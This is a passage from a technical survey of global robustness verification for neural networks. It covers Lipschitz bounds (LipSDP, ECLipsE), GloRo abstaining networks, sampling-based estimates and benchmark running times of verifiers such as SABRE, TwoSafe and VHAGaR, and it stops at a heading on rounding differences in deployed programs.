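LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, takes account of how the layers interact. It uses the fact that a ReLU's output difference Δout always lies between 0 and its input difference Δin:

Δout × (Δin − Δout) ≥ 0

This quadratic inequality describes the bow tie from the section on linear constraints exactly. LipSDP gives each neuron's inequality a non-negative weight and adds them up. It then searches for the weights that prove the largest possible F in

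F × ‖output difference‖² ≤ ‖input difference‖²

The Lipschitz bound is K = √(1/F). The search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues. For the small network, giving both neurons a weight of 1 proves F = 1/4, so K = 2.

The network ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) shows how LipSDP can improve on the product of norms. Its output is |t|, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of norms is 2. LipSDP gives 1, because when t rises, the first neuron can only rise and the second can only fall. Subtracting the second neuron instead of adding it gives the network on which SABRE's splits on differences failed. The true constant is still 1, but LipSDP gives 2, because its constraints ignore the biases and the domain and so allow both neurons to be on at once.

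The matrix grows with every layer. Xu and Sivaranjani describe LipSDP's computational complexity as exponential in depth, while *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as having polynomial-time guarantees. The second description fits the theory of semidefinite programs better, but both papers report that LipSDP becomes impractical for deep networks.

*ECLipsE* (2024) replaces the large problem with a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the running time grows only linearly with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani extended it to use information about a limited input region. Each step computes how far every neuron's value can move within the region, which may show that some neurons stay on or off. In tests on random networks with 30 to 70 layers, plain LipSDP exceeded the one-hour limit. Applying LipSDP to blocks of ten layers was fast enough, but multiplying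 the blocks' constants brings back some of the looseness of the product bound. With 40 layers of 100 neurons, the extended method's bound was more than ten million times tighter than split LipSDP's.

That improvement is mostly irrelevant to a global guarantee. The region was a ball of radius 1 in which the network was nearly flat, and Xu and Sivaranjani recommend the older ECLipsE for large regions. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that another successor, EP-LipSDP, rewrites LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem and keeps its optimal bound, and that ECLipsE is nearly as tight as LipSDP. For a deep network, ECLipsE therefore looks like the better choice for speed and EP-LipSDP for tightness. Plain LipSDP may be enough for many embedded networks. It handled up to 25 layers of 40 neurons within ten minutes, and an ACAS Xu network has only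 six layers of 50.

### Networks that abstain near a boundary

A tighter bound cannot help if the network's true Lipschitz constant is large. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, instead train the network to have a small Lipschitz bound and then use that bound for every prediction. Their GloRo networks have one extra output, which means "abstain".

Let j be the class with the highest score, and let Kᵢ be a Lipschitz bound for the score of class i. The score of the extra output is

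abstain = the largest value of scoreᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε over all classes i other than j

This is the score the closest rival class would have if its score rose as much as possible and class j's score fell as much as possible. If class j's score is still higher, no input change of size up to ε can alter the class, and the network outputs j. Otherwise it abstains.

Leino and colleagues call a network globally robust if no two inputs within ε of each other receive different classes, not counting abstentions. This resembles the symmetric confidence definition, with a margin in place of τ. Running the test with ε/2 is enough to guarantee robustness at ε. If the network classifies two inputs at most ε apart without abstaining, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both, so it must have the same class as each of them.

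In the small classifier, the class "low" has a constant score, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. To protect all pairs within 0.1, we run the test with 0.05. With K = 4 for the class "high", the required margin is 0.2, and the classifier abstains whenever the network's output is between 0.8 and 1.2, which happens on 28% of the unit square. With the exact K = 2, it would abstain on 14.5%. Both versions are sound, but the looser bound makes the classifier abstain on almost twice as many inputs. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) mentions the same drawback and proposes a variant that certifies a set of the k highest-scoring classes rather than a single answer.

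### Training and running a GloRo network

The simplest training method treats "abstain" as one more class that is never correct. The usual cross-entropy loss then penalises the network unless its answer is both right and certified. Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss with two parts:

loss = classification error + λ × (distance between the outputs with and without the abstain option)

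The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A steep network abstains more often, so both versions lower the Lipschitz bound.

The norms come from the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector's growth rate settles. A few repetitions per training step are enough, even though the result may be slightly too low. The method has to run to convergence before anyone relies on the guarantee.

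All of this happens before the product ships. The device only stores the finished constants, and for ten classes the test needs nine additions and a few comparisons after the normal computation. Apart from rounding errors, the result is as certain as the bound on K. On a desktop graphics card, Leino and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds for certifying the whole CIFAR-10 test set this way, 5.8 seconds with local Lipschitz bounds, and more than ten hours with randomized smoothing, which runs the network on thousands of noisy copies of each image. A small device would be slower, but the test would still add very little computation to an ordinary prediction.

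### The accuracy lost

The table shows the results Leino and colleagues reported in 2021. "Under attack" is the accuracy under a strong gradient-based attack, and the last column counts images that the network both classified correctly and certified. Tiny-ImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and Euclidean ε | Ordinary network | GloRo network | GloRo under attack | GloRo correct and certified |
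|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 85.7% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.9% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

Training the network for robustness lowers its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by almost nine percentage points. The network also abstains on at least 18.6% of the images, which it classifies correctly but cannot certify. A driver-assistance system that abstained on about a fifth of its camera frames would need a very reliable fallback.

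The protection also covers only small changes. A colour image in CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, so a Euclidean change of 36/255 spread evenly over them alters each by about 0.65/255, less than one brightness step of an ordinary digital image. The cruise control study allowed every value to change by 2/255.

Part of the loss comes from the looseness of the bound. On CIFAR-10, the product of norms gave an upper bound of 15.8 on the Lipschitz constant, and a search for steep places found a slope of 11.0, so the true constant lies between the two. If it were 11.0, the certified share would rise from 58% to 64%, which would still leave most of the gap to ordinary accuracy. Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of points that a local bound can certify, some other classifier certifies the same points with a global bound, but training may not find it. Their best results used the MinMax activation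 function instead of ReLU, so a manufacturer with a finished ReLU network would have to train a new one, as with DeepGlobal.

### gRoMA: sampling around a hundred images per class

Sampling gives a probability rather than a proof, but it needs neither retraining nor access to the weights. Testers only have to run the network, so they can even sample the finished program on the device.

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, estimate how often a random change of size up to ε changes the confidence in a given class by less than δ. Their tool works in three steps:

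1. It draws a number of labelled images of the class and keeps those that the network classifies correctly.
2. For each image it runs RoMA, an earlier method for a single input. As Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe, this estimates the probability that a random change causes a misclassification. It records the confidence in wrong classes on random perturbations and fits a normal distribution, which gives a probability for failures too rare to appear in the sample.
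3. It averages the results for the class and uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random values is likely to be from its expected value, to estimate the error.

They tested a CIFAR-10 network with 797,788 parameters, using 100 images per class, ε = 0.04 and δ = 0.07. Testing each class took less than 21 minutes. The scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. According to the paper, the probability that a score is wrong by more than five percentage points is below 0.16% for every class.

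Levy and colleagues conclude that some classes are significantly more robust than others, but these figures do not establish that, because the allowed error of five points is more than ten times the 0.39-point gap between the best and worst classes. The aeroplane class is also easier than the others because its images all show a single model, the Airbus A320-200.

The error estimate depends on a strong assumption. For 100 scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives no useful bound on the probability of an error above five points, because its limit is 100%. Levy and colleagues get a small probability by assuming that the scores lie within five standard deviations of their average, with the standard deviation taken from the same sample. They justify this with a normal distribution and a statistical test of its tails. But scores so close to 100% have almost no room above the average,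 so a symmetric distribution seems doubtful. Without the assumption, limiting the probability of such an error to 0.16% would take about 1,430 images per class, which is still feasible.

### Exact tests for each image

*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) defines tower robustness as the probability that the network is right about a random point within ε of an image drawn at random from the data distribution. This definition does not use the normal distribution.

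For each test image, the method samples random perturbations and runs an exact binomial test of whether the share of wrong answers is at most κ. The significance level α limits the chance that an image passes when it should not. If a share q of images passes, tower robustness is at least

(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α)

With κ = α = 0.1, an image passes if the network gets all 22 samples right. The bound then cannot exceed 73.6%, even if every image passes. With κ = α = 0.01, an image needs at least 459 samples, and the bound can reach 97%. This improves on earlier methods, in which a more lenient κ raised the score, because a tester who wants a better certificate has to take more samples.

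The published derivation of the formula has a plus sign where the law of total probability gives a minus. With the correct sign, the denominator is 1 − α. The error only makes the bound lower than necessary, so the guarantee remains valid. More importantly, the formula assumes that q is known exactly, but a test set can only estimate it. With 10,000 independently drawn images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence.

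Mu and Lim compared six ways of training a network. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 in each pixel value, a method that trains on the worst of a set of random perturbations had the best lower bound, just over 90.6%. Ordinary adversarial training came second with just over 80%. This ranking is for random changes and could reverse under attack, because adversarial training prepares a network for deliberate changes.

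### Images from a generative model

Both sampling methods begin with a fixed collection of images. Fijalkow and Gupta instead use a generator, a network that turns random noise into images of a chosen class. They call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it correctly classifies the image generated from a random noise vector and every image generated from a noise vector within ε of it. Because ε limits the change in the noise rather than in the pixels, a small step in the noise can make a digit slant or thicken, which a limit on each pixel would rule out.

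The generator has to produce realistic images, so Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who identified 96 correctly. The other four were unreadable or wrong. A classifier therefore can't fairly be expected to score much above 96% on such images.

Several classifiers that scored above 99% on the MNIST test set scored differently on generated images. On images from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted digits, a small classifier trained without such digits scored 92.8%, and a large one trained with them scored 97.7%. Classifiers ranked similarly under two generators trained on separate halves of a larger dataset, which suggests that the rankings do not depend heavily on the choice of generator. But both halves came from the same source, so the comparison cannot show what that source lacks.

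These scores only measure accuracy on single images. Testing the robustness definition requires a local proof for each noise vector, and 10,000 vectors give a precision of about one percentage point. At 30 seconds to two minutes per proof, one classifier would take between three and a half days and two weeks. In 2019, Fijalkow and Gupta considered this impractical for comparing many networks and searched for counterexamples instead. Their attacks took less than a minute to find pairs of similar, realistic digits that the network classified differently.

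### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Researchers who favour sampling argue that eliminating every adversarial input is the wrong target. Levy and colleagues point out that safety-critical systems can be acceptable if failures are unlikely enough. Mu and Lim add that an image fails a strict test whether one neighbour in a billion is misclassified or half of them are, although the difference matters in practice.

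This is reasonable for sensor noise if the sampled noise resembles real noise. But the required probabilities are much smaller than those in the experiments. If the cruise control camera, which takes ten images per second, had gRoMA's best score of 99.91%, random noise would cause an excessive change in confidence about once every two minutes.

The argument fails against an attacker. Suppose a score adds up 784 pixel values with the same weight w. An attacker who lowers every pixel by ε reduces the score by 784wε. If each pixel instead changes at random between −ε and ε, the standard deviation of the score is only about 16wε. The attack is 48 standard deviations from the average, so no feasible number of random samples would come near it, but a single gradient calculation can find it. A network can therefore have a tower robustness of almost 100% and still fail on every image under attack.

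Exact verifiers and Lipschitz bounds cover any input an attacker might choose, but a network may be too large for exact verification and too steep for a useful Lipschitz bound. As a compromise, Mu and Lim suggest proving local robustness for as many test images as possible and sampling around the rest. Each image with a proof counts as fully robust, which raises the overall estimate and adds no sampling error. The combined figure is still a probability over the data distribution, so anyone who expects deliberate attacks also needs to know the share of images with proofs.

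## Running time on benchmark networks

Published running times for global verifiers range from under a second to several hours, and many problems are still unsolved at the time limit. The table lists the main evaluations.

| Tool | Property | Networks | Input domain | ε | Time limit | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE (2026) | Output changes by at most δ | Five, with 305 to 9,518 neurons | ACAS Xu: operating range. Images: small boxes around seed images | 0.1 for ACAS Xu, 1/256 to 3/256 for images | 420 to 7,200 s | Not named | 319 of 817 problems solved, including those RaVeN solves alone |
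| TwoSafe (2026) | Confident predictions keep their class | Four, with 7 to 500 ReLUs | Whole normalised range, but a narrow box for ACAS Xu | 0.001 to 0.1 | 2 h | 64-core AMD EPYC 7713, 32 GB memory | Proofs in 0.7 s to 1.9 h, several timeouts |
| VHAGaR (2024) | Smallest safe margin | Six, with 20 to 2,077 neurons | All possible images | 0.05 or 0.1 for changes to all pixels | 3 h per pair of classes | Two EPYC 7713 processors, 2 TB memory, eight A100 GPUs | Average times from 0.1 min to the full 3 h |
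| Interleaved twin encoding (2022) | Output changes by at most δ | Eight, with 8 to 5,824 neurons | Whole input domain | 0.001 or 2/255 | 24 h for the exact methods in the comparison | Not listed with the timings | Upper bounds in 0.3 s to 4.8 h |
| DeepGlobal in Z3 (2023) | No meaningful input on a class boundary | Sliding door networks for two image datasets | Boxes around prototype images | Not used in the search | Not specified | Not named | Examples found, no times given |

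### SABRE and the choice of split

SABRE first uses RaVeN, which computes linear bounds on the difference between two runs, and splits the problem only if those bounds are inconclusive. Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on an ACAS Xu network, two MNIST networks, a CIFAR-10 network and a network for GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN alone | SABRE adds | Still open |
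|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 121 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 71 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 125 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 75 |
| Total | | 817 | 115 | 204 | 498 |

Splitting nearly triples the number of solved problems, but 61% remain open. The published counts do not separate proofs from counterexamples.

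The paper gives times as percentages of the ten-minute limit. On ACAS Xu, these correspond to about 3 seconds for RaVeN and 86 seconds for SABRE, which examined 116 sub-problems on average. On the convolutional MNIST network, RaVeN took about 57 seconds, while SABRE took about 400 seconds to examine only 26 sub-problems. SABRE therefore spent about 15 seconds on each MNIST sub-problem, compared with 0.7 seconds on ACAS Xu, and could examine only about 40 within the limit.

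Fukuda and colleagues also ran variants of SABRE that choose splits differently. ClasIS and DualIS split on individual neurons. ClasIS chooses the neuron by analyzing each run separately, while DualIS uses SABRE's own dual problem. A third variant splits on differences, like SABRE, but picks them at random. The counts below exclude the problems that RaVeN solves alone.

| Benchmark | SABRE | Random differences | ClasIS | DualIS |
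|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 67 | 44 | 12 | 9 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 54 | 44 | 23 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 27 | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 23 | 8 | 28 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 33 | 9 | 24 | 23 |

On ACAS Xu, the kind of split matters more than the choice of neuron, since even random splits on differences solve more than three times as many problems as well-chosen splits on individual neurons do. On GTSRB, however, random splits on differences do much worse than either variant that splits on individual neurons.

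CIFAR-10 is the one benchmark where SABRE loses. The result depends on ε:

| ε | Time limit | SABRE | ClasIS | DualIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 1,800 s | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| 2/256 | 3,600 s | 10 | 8 | 11 |
| 3/256 | 7,200 s | 8 | 4 | 4 |

SABRE's deficit comes entirely from the smallest ε. The time limit doubles at each step up in ε, so some of SABRE's improvement at larger ε could be due to the extra time.

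The published averages also suggest that the variants solved many problems that SABRE missed. On ACAS Xu, SABRE's average time is 20.50% of the limit in the comparison with RaVeN. It is 34.24% in the comparison with the variants, which covers every problem that at least one method solved and counts a timeout as 100%. If the lower figure covers only the problems SABRE solved, the difference corresponds to 14 timeouts on problems that another variant solved. The same calculation gives 6, 5, 26 and 8 for the other benchmarks, in the order of the table. All five results are within 0.02 of a whole number, which makes the assumption credible. Together, the methods would then have solved 378 problems, compared with the 319 that SABRE solved alone, which is a good argument for combining the two kinds of split.

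### The largest ε that SABRE can prove

A designer may prefer to know how much disturbance a network provably tolerates. Fukuda and colleagues used binary search to find the largest ε that each method could prove, allowing 20 minutes per problem for ACAS Xu, 45 minutes for MNIST and five hours for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

SABRE's advantage was clearest on ACAS Xu and the fully connected MNIST network. On a substantial share of those problems, only SABRE could prove robustness for an ε above zero within the limit. On CIFAR-10, it performed about as well as both individual variants. On GTSRB, it proved a larger ε than DualIS on five problems and a smaller one on two. SABRE and ClasIS each proved the larger ε on five.

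Over all benchmarks, SABRE's average advantage was between 0.26 and 0.38 standard deviations, depending on the method it was compared with. Fukuda and colleagues call this moderate. The usual convention treats 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium, so the gain is smaller than one would expect from the counts of solved problems. Part of the reason may be that the search on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used steps of at least 1/256, which hides smaller improvements.

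### TwoSafe's times and thresholds

Athavale and colleagues tested TwoSafe, the zonotope-based tool, on both confidence definitions. The asymmetric definition requires that a confident prediction not change class at all, while the symmetric definition only requires pairs of confident predictions to agree. In this selection from their results, a time without a comment means the property was proved.

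| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school, 7 ReLUs | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.45 s | 1.99 s |
| Particle classifier, 80 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.7 | Timeout | Timeout |
| | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | 58 s |
| | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.70 s | 38 s |
| | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2.35 s | 5.40 s |
| ACAS Xu, 300 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | 6,914 s |
| | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
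| Activity recognition, 500 ReLUs | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.40 s | 11 s |
| | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s |
| | 0.01 | 0.7 | Out of memory | Timeout |
| | 0.01 | 0.8 | Timeout | Timeout |
| | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | 11 s |
| | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.50 s | 7.24 s |

The number of ReLUs predicts running time poorly. TwoSafe proved the largest network robust at τ = 0.6 in 1.4 seconds, but in two hours it could not determine whether the particle classifier, which has 80 ReLUs, was robust at τ = 0.7.

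Running time depends heavily on the number of splits. TwoSafe proved every successful case on the activity-recognition network without splitting. For the symmetric property on ACAS Xu, it needed 2,838 splits at τ = 0.99 and 168,798 at τ = 0.6. Each split took about 50 milliseconds in the first case and 40 in the second, so almost all of the difference in time comes from the number of splits.

Splitting works well for ACAS Xu because the network has only five inputs, which give the initial zonotope 15 directions. The activity-recognition network starts with 1,683 directions, so halving one of them probably changes little. This would explain why TwoSafe proves that network robust either at once or not at all.

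According to Athavale and colleagues, proof time falls smoothly as τ rises, because the property then covers fewer inputs. The ACAS Xu times support this, but verification of the particle classifier times out at τ = 0.8 and succeeds in 0.7 seconds at 0.9. On the activity-recognition network at ε = 0.01, TwoSafe refutes the symmetric property with a counterexample at τ = 0.6 and proves it at 0.9, each in 11 seconds, but times out at 0.7 and 0.8. Verification is probably slowest near the lowest τ at which the property holds. Someone who needs a guarantee quickly may do better to raise τ slightly than to wait longer.

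The symmetric property is weaker than the asymmetric one but often takes longer to prove. For the particle classifier at τ = 0.9, it took 54 times as long. Since the asymmetric property implies the symmetric one, it makes sense to try the asymmetric proof first, with a short time limit. An asymmetric proof at one threshold also proves both properties at every higher threshold, so the 1.4-second proof for the activity-recognition network at ε = 0.001 covers all ten combinations of property and threshold that the paper tests at that ε.

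### Comparison with the Marabou-based method

Before TwoSafe, the only published results for these definitions came from the 2024 Marabou-based method, which its developers had tested on networks with up to 15 ReLUs. Athavale and colleagues contrast this with TwoSafe's 500 ReLUs, in a single network whose training made it easier to verify.

On the tiny law-school network, TwoSafe is faster than the older method in three of four tests, but both finish every test in 1.3 to 2.4 seconds. The difference is greater on the larger networks. On the particle classifier, the older method either reports a false counterexample within three seconds or times out. It also times out on every asymmetric ACAS Xu problem and runs out of memory on every activity-recognition problem.

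The ACAS Xu proofs show that TwoSafe can handle a deeper network, though, as noted earlier, they may not cover any predictions.

### What VHAGaR's speed-up factors measure

VHAGaR searches for the smallest safe margin of a class with an exact solver that works on two copies of the network. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report three large numbers that are easy to confuse:

- 130.6 is how many times faster VHAGaR is than Marabou, on average.
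- 154.7 is the average gap between Marabou's lower and upper bounds on the margin. VHAGaR's average gap is 1.9.
- 78.6 is how many times faster VHAGaR is than a version of itself that has neither the constraints between the two copies nor the attack.

To compare VHAGaR with Marabou, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen extended Marabou with a binary search over the margin. Both tools had three hours for each pair of a class and a wrong class. The ratio of Marabou's published time to VHAGaR's averages about 133, close to the reported figure. More than a third of that average comes from two brightness tests on a network with 20 neurons, which took VHAGaR 0.1 and 0.2 minutes and Marabou more than two and a half hours each. The median ratio is about 37, and VHAGaR's total time is about a fifth of Marabou's. These ratios could be much larger without the time limit, since Marabou reached it in 39 of the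 48 tests.

The average gap of 154.7 is a poor measure of Marabou's precision. In every listed test, Marabou's upper bound is higher than any margin the network can produce, so it did not prove any prediction safe. The gaps also seem to be in raw score units, because converting the published percentages to those units gives averages of about 1.8 and 170, close to the reported ones. If so, networks with large scores contribute more to the average, and about two thirds of Marabou's average comes from the largest MNIST network.

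The factor of 78.6 is the average of six ratios. Four of them, for brightness and translation, lie between 2 and 5. The other two are 200, for blackening a small square, and 257, for changing the pixels in such a square. These two perturbations leave most of the image unchanged, and the constraints between the two copies help most in such cases. The tests do not include small changes to every pixel, where the constraints hardly help. The attack contributes much less than the constraints. With the constraints but without the attack, VHAGaR would be only 1.7 times slower.

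### VHAGaR's times by perturbation

VHAGaR's running time depends heavily on the perturbation. The table shows averages over pairs of classes for two convolutional MNIST networks. The bounds on the smallest safe margin are percentages of the highest margin the network can give the class.

| Perturbation | 550 neurons: time | 550 neurons: bounds | 2,077 neurons: time | 2,077 neurons: bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
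| All pixels, by up to 0.05 | 180 min | 23–44% | 4.9 min | 25% |
| Brightness, by up to 0.1 | 180 min | 15–22% | 88 min | 9–13% |
| Black square of 5 × 5 pixels in a corner | 0.8 min | 9% | 1.8 min | 2% |
| Patch of up to 9 × 9 pixels near the centre | 0.5 min | 36% | 0.7 min | 61% |
| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels | 3.8 min | 93% | 3.5 min | 99% |
| Rotation by 10 degrees | 1.6 min | 80–81% | 1.6 min | 79% |

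The larger network is much easier to verify against changes to all pixels, so size is a poor guide to running time here too. VHAGaR took less than four minutes to analyze a shift of a few pixels on the 2,077-neuron network, but the resulting guarantee is of little use for ordinary digits. It covers only predictions with a margin of at least about 99% of the maximum, and the most confident images in the dataset reach only about 42%. Many predictions with lower margins may also keep their class after the shift, but at least one with a margin near 99% does not.

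Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen also compared VHAGaR with sampling 70,000 inputs, either from the dataset or at random. Sampling was about 116 times faster, but it gives only lower bounds. VHAGaR's lower bounds were on average 9 times higher than those from dataset inputs and 26 times higher than those from random inputs.

### The interleaved twin encoding

The interleaved twin encoding bounds the output change with linear constraints on the differences between two runs. Wang and colleagues compared it with two exact methods, Reluplex and a plain MILP. The five smallest networks use Auto MPG, a car fuel-consumption dataset, with ε = 0.001. The others are convolutional MNIST networks with ε = 2/255.

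| Neurons | Reluplex | Plain MILP | Interleaved encoding | Bound compared with the exact or best known value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 1.13 times the exact value |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 1.37 times |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 1.32 times |
| 32 | Over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 1.40 times |
| 64 | Over 24 h | Over 24 h | 50 s | At most 1.6 times |
| 1,416 | | | 4.8 h | At most 1.9 times |
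| 3,872 | | | 3.3 h | At most 1.9 times |
| 5,824 | | | 3.5 h | At most 2.9 times |

The running time of the exact methods can grow quickly with the number of neurons. Going from 12 to 16 neurons multiplies Reluplex's time by more than 200, and going from 16 to 32 multiplies the plain MILP's time by more than 90. Up to 16 neurons, the plain MILP is the best choice because it is faster than the interleaved encoding and gives the exact answer.

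For networks with 64 or more neurons, the exact maximum output change is unknown. For the MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues used attacks on the dataset to find actual output changes. The true maximum lies between the largest of these and the certified bound, so the last column shows the most by which the bound could exceed the true maximum. The column covers only two of the ten outputs because they published results only for those. A stronger attack would find larger changes and make the same bounds look tighter.

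Wang and colleagues conclude that exact methods cannot certify within a day networks with more than 64 neurons. Their conclusion covers only the solvers and encodings they tested. Two years later, VHAGaR found almost exact margins for some perturbations on a network with 2,077 neurons, though for a different property and on a much more powerful computer.

### DeepGlobal has no published times to compare

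DeepGlobal relies on a special type of network whose decision regions a program can list. The 2020 preprint reports no solving times, and neither do Zhang and colleagues for their Z3 version. They mention a time limit that some searches could reach, but not its length. They also simplify the constraints before the main search, which they say improves efficiency, but they don't measure the improvement.

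A full proof for the smallest MNIST network in the preprint could take almost 3.9 million queries, as calculated earlier. At one second per query, that would take about 45 days on a single processor. The queries can run in parallel, but those near the end of the list contain thousands of either-or conditions and may take longer than a second each.

### What makes a problem slow

Unstable neurons affect running time most directly, because each one adds approximation error or another case to check. Fukuda and colleagues varied the number of unstable neurons indirectly, by changing how many inputs the disturbance could affect. They used 45 problems at each setting.

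| Share of inputs disturbed | Unstable ReLUs | Solved by SABRE | Solved by ClasIS | Solved by DualIS | SABRE's average time (share of limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17 | 41 | 39 | 40 | 7% |
| 25% | 36 | 40 | 28 | 28 | 11% |
| 50% | 83 | 35 | 20 | 18 | 27% |
| 100% | 406 | 24 | 15 | 17 | 30% |

The count of unstable ReLUs is out of 2,068, exactly twice the size of the fully connected MNIST network, so it seems to cover both runs. Disturbing 100% of the inputs instead of 50% produced almost five times as many unstable ReLUs. The individual variants became much less successful at the first increase in the share of disturbed inputs, while SABRE stayed successful until half of the inputs were disturbed.

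TwoSafe's results on ACAS Xu and activity recognition suggest that the number of inputs also determines whether splitting the input domain is practical. The number of inputs matters less when the first bounds are tight enough.

A larger ε usually makes a proof harder because the two runs can differ more at every layer. For the activity-recognition network, proofs that took under two seconds at ε = 0.001 timed out or ran out of memory at ε = 0.01, except at the highest threshold. VHAGaR can run faster when larger changes are allowed. On a network with 100 neurons, it took 3.9 minutes when every pixel could change by up to 0.05, but 0.4 minutes when the limit was 0.1. VHAGaR searches for the most confident prediction that can fail, so a stronger disturbance probably makes a good solution easier to find, which lets the solver discard more cases.

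A wider domain makes more neurons unstable, as the small example network showed, but none of these evaluations isolates the effect of width. Fukuda and colleagues tested boxes of three widths at each ε for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but their published counts combine all three.

### Why the figures do not give a ranking

SABRE handled the largest network, with 9,518 neurons, but ranking the tools by network size alone would be misleading because SABRE's image problems cover only pairs of inputs inside a small box around one seed image. In the widest boxes, each pixel can vary over at most 24/256 of its range, or about 9%. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, such a box fills less than 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ of the input space. These problems still compare two runs, but their coverage is much closer to that of local robustness than the coverage of the VHAGaR problems, which include every possible image.

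TwoSafe takes longer than SABRE on ACAS Xu, but the two tools check different properties, so the times don't show which is faster. SABRE limits the change in one output at ε = 0.1, while TwoSafe checks whether confident predictions keep their class at ε = 0.001. Their input domains may also differ. Fukuda and colleagues take theirs from what they call the operational envelopes of the original benchmark. In TwoSafe's box, three of the five inputs have ranges narrower than 0.1, so at SABRE's ε those inputs could jump from one end of their range to the other.

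The methods also return different kinds of results. SABRE gives a verdict for a chosen δ, and even a large network can be easy to check if δ is generous. The interleaved encoding always returns a bound, which may be too loose to use, and VHAGaR returns an interval that may still be wide after three hours. TwoSafe and VHAGaR ran on the same type of processor, but VHAGaR used two of them, over 60 times as much memory, and eight graphics cards for its attack.

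SABRE and the interleaved encoding could be compared directly, since both bound the change in an output. But Fukuda and colleagues compare SABRE only with RaVeN, which uses the same linear bounds on differences, and with their own variants. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen could not evaluate the interleaved encoding because its code was not available at the time.

### Global properties and the yearly competition

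VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, solves this problem for local robustness by giving every tool the same networks, properties and time limits, but it does not seem to do so for global robustness. Athavale and colleagues, who cite the 2025 competition as a source for their ACAS Xu benchmark, state that no standard set of global problems exists. Fukuda and colleagues say the competition's benchmarks are typically local, and had to define their own domains and pairs of inputs to turn them into global problems.

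The typical problem in the 2026 competition is still a single image with a single ε, so a global category seems unlikely. The file format is less of an obstacle than before, since a VNN-LIB 2.0 query can apply the same network twice. Organisers would still have to agree on a definition of global robustness, because a problem that limits the output change cannot be used to test a tool that only checks confident predictions.

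## Differences between the verified network and the program on the device

Global verifiers such as SABRE and TwoSafe prove properties of a mathematical function with fixed weights and exact arithmetic. The device runs a program that approximates this function. The program may store the weights with fewer digits or leave some out, and the processor rounds almost every intermediate result. The proof covers the program only if we can also bound how much the program's output differs from the function's.

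### Where the differences come from

A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so rounding can change the result of each operation by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of its value. With 16-bit numbers, the error can reach 0.0005 of the value. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done first.

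A neuron with hundreds of inputs needs hundreds of additions, and the compiler or the hardware often chooses their order. Compilers also merge several operations into one, which changes where rounding happens. *TAO* (2025) names reordered sums, merged operations and scheduling as reasons the same network can give different outputs on deployed systems.

Small chips often use low-bit integers instead of floating-point numbers. Quantisation replaces each number with a whole number times a fixed scale. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, so for weights between −1 and 1 the levels are about 0.008 apart, and rounding moves each weight by up to 0.004. The program also rounds the neurons' values and clips any that fall outside the representable range.

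Pruning sets some weights to zero to save memory. Developers often retrain the network afterwards, which changes the remaining weights too.

Preprocessing affects the ε that the proof must cover, but not the network's weights. A verifier applies ε at the network's input, whereas the disturbance happens at the sensor. If the software normalises each reading by dividing it by 0.25, a sensor error of 0.01 becomes 0.04 at the network's input, so the proof must hold for ε = 0.04. The required ε is harder to work out for the activity-recognition network because its 561 inputs are calculated from the raw sensor signals, and one disturbed signal can change many of them.

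### "Robust" verdicts that rounding overturned

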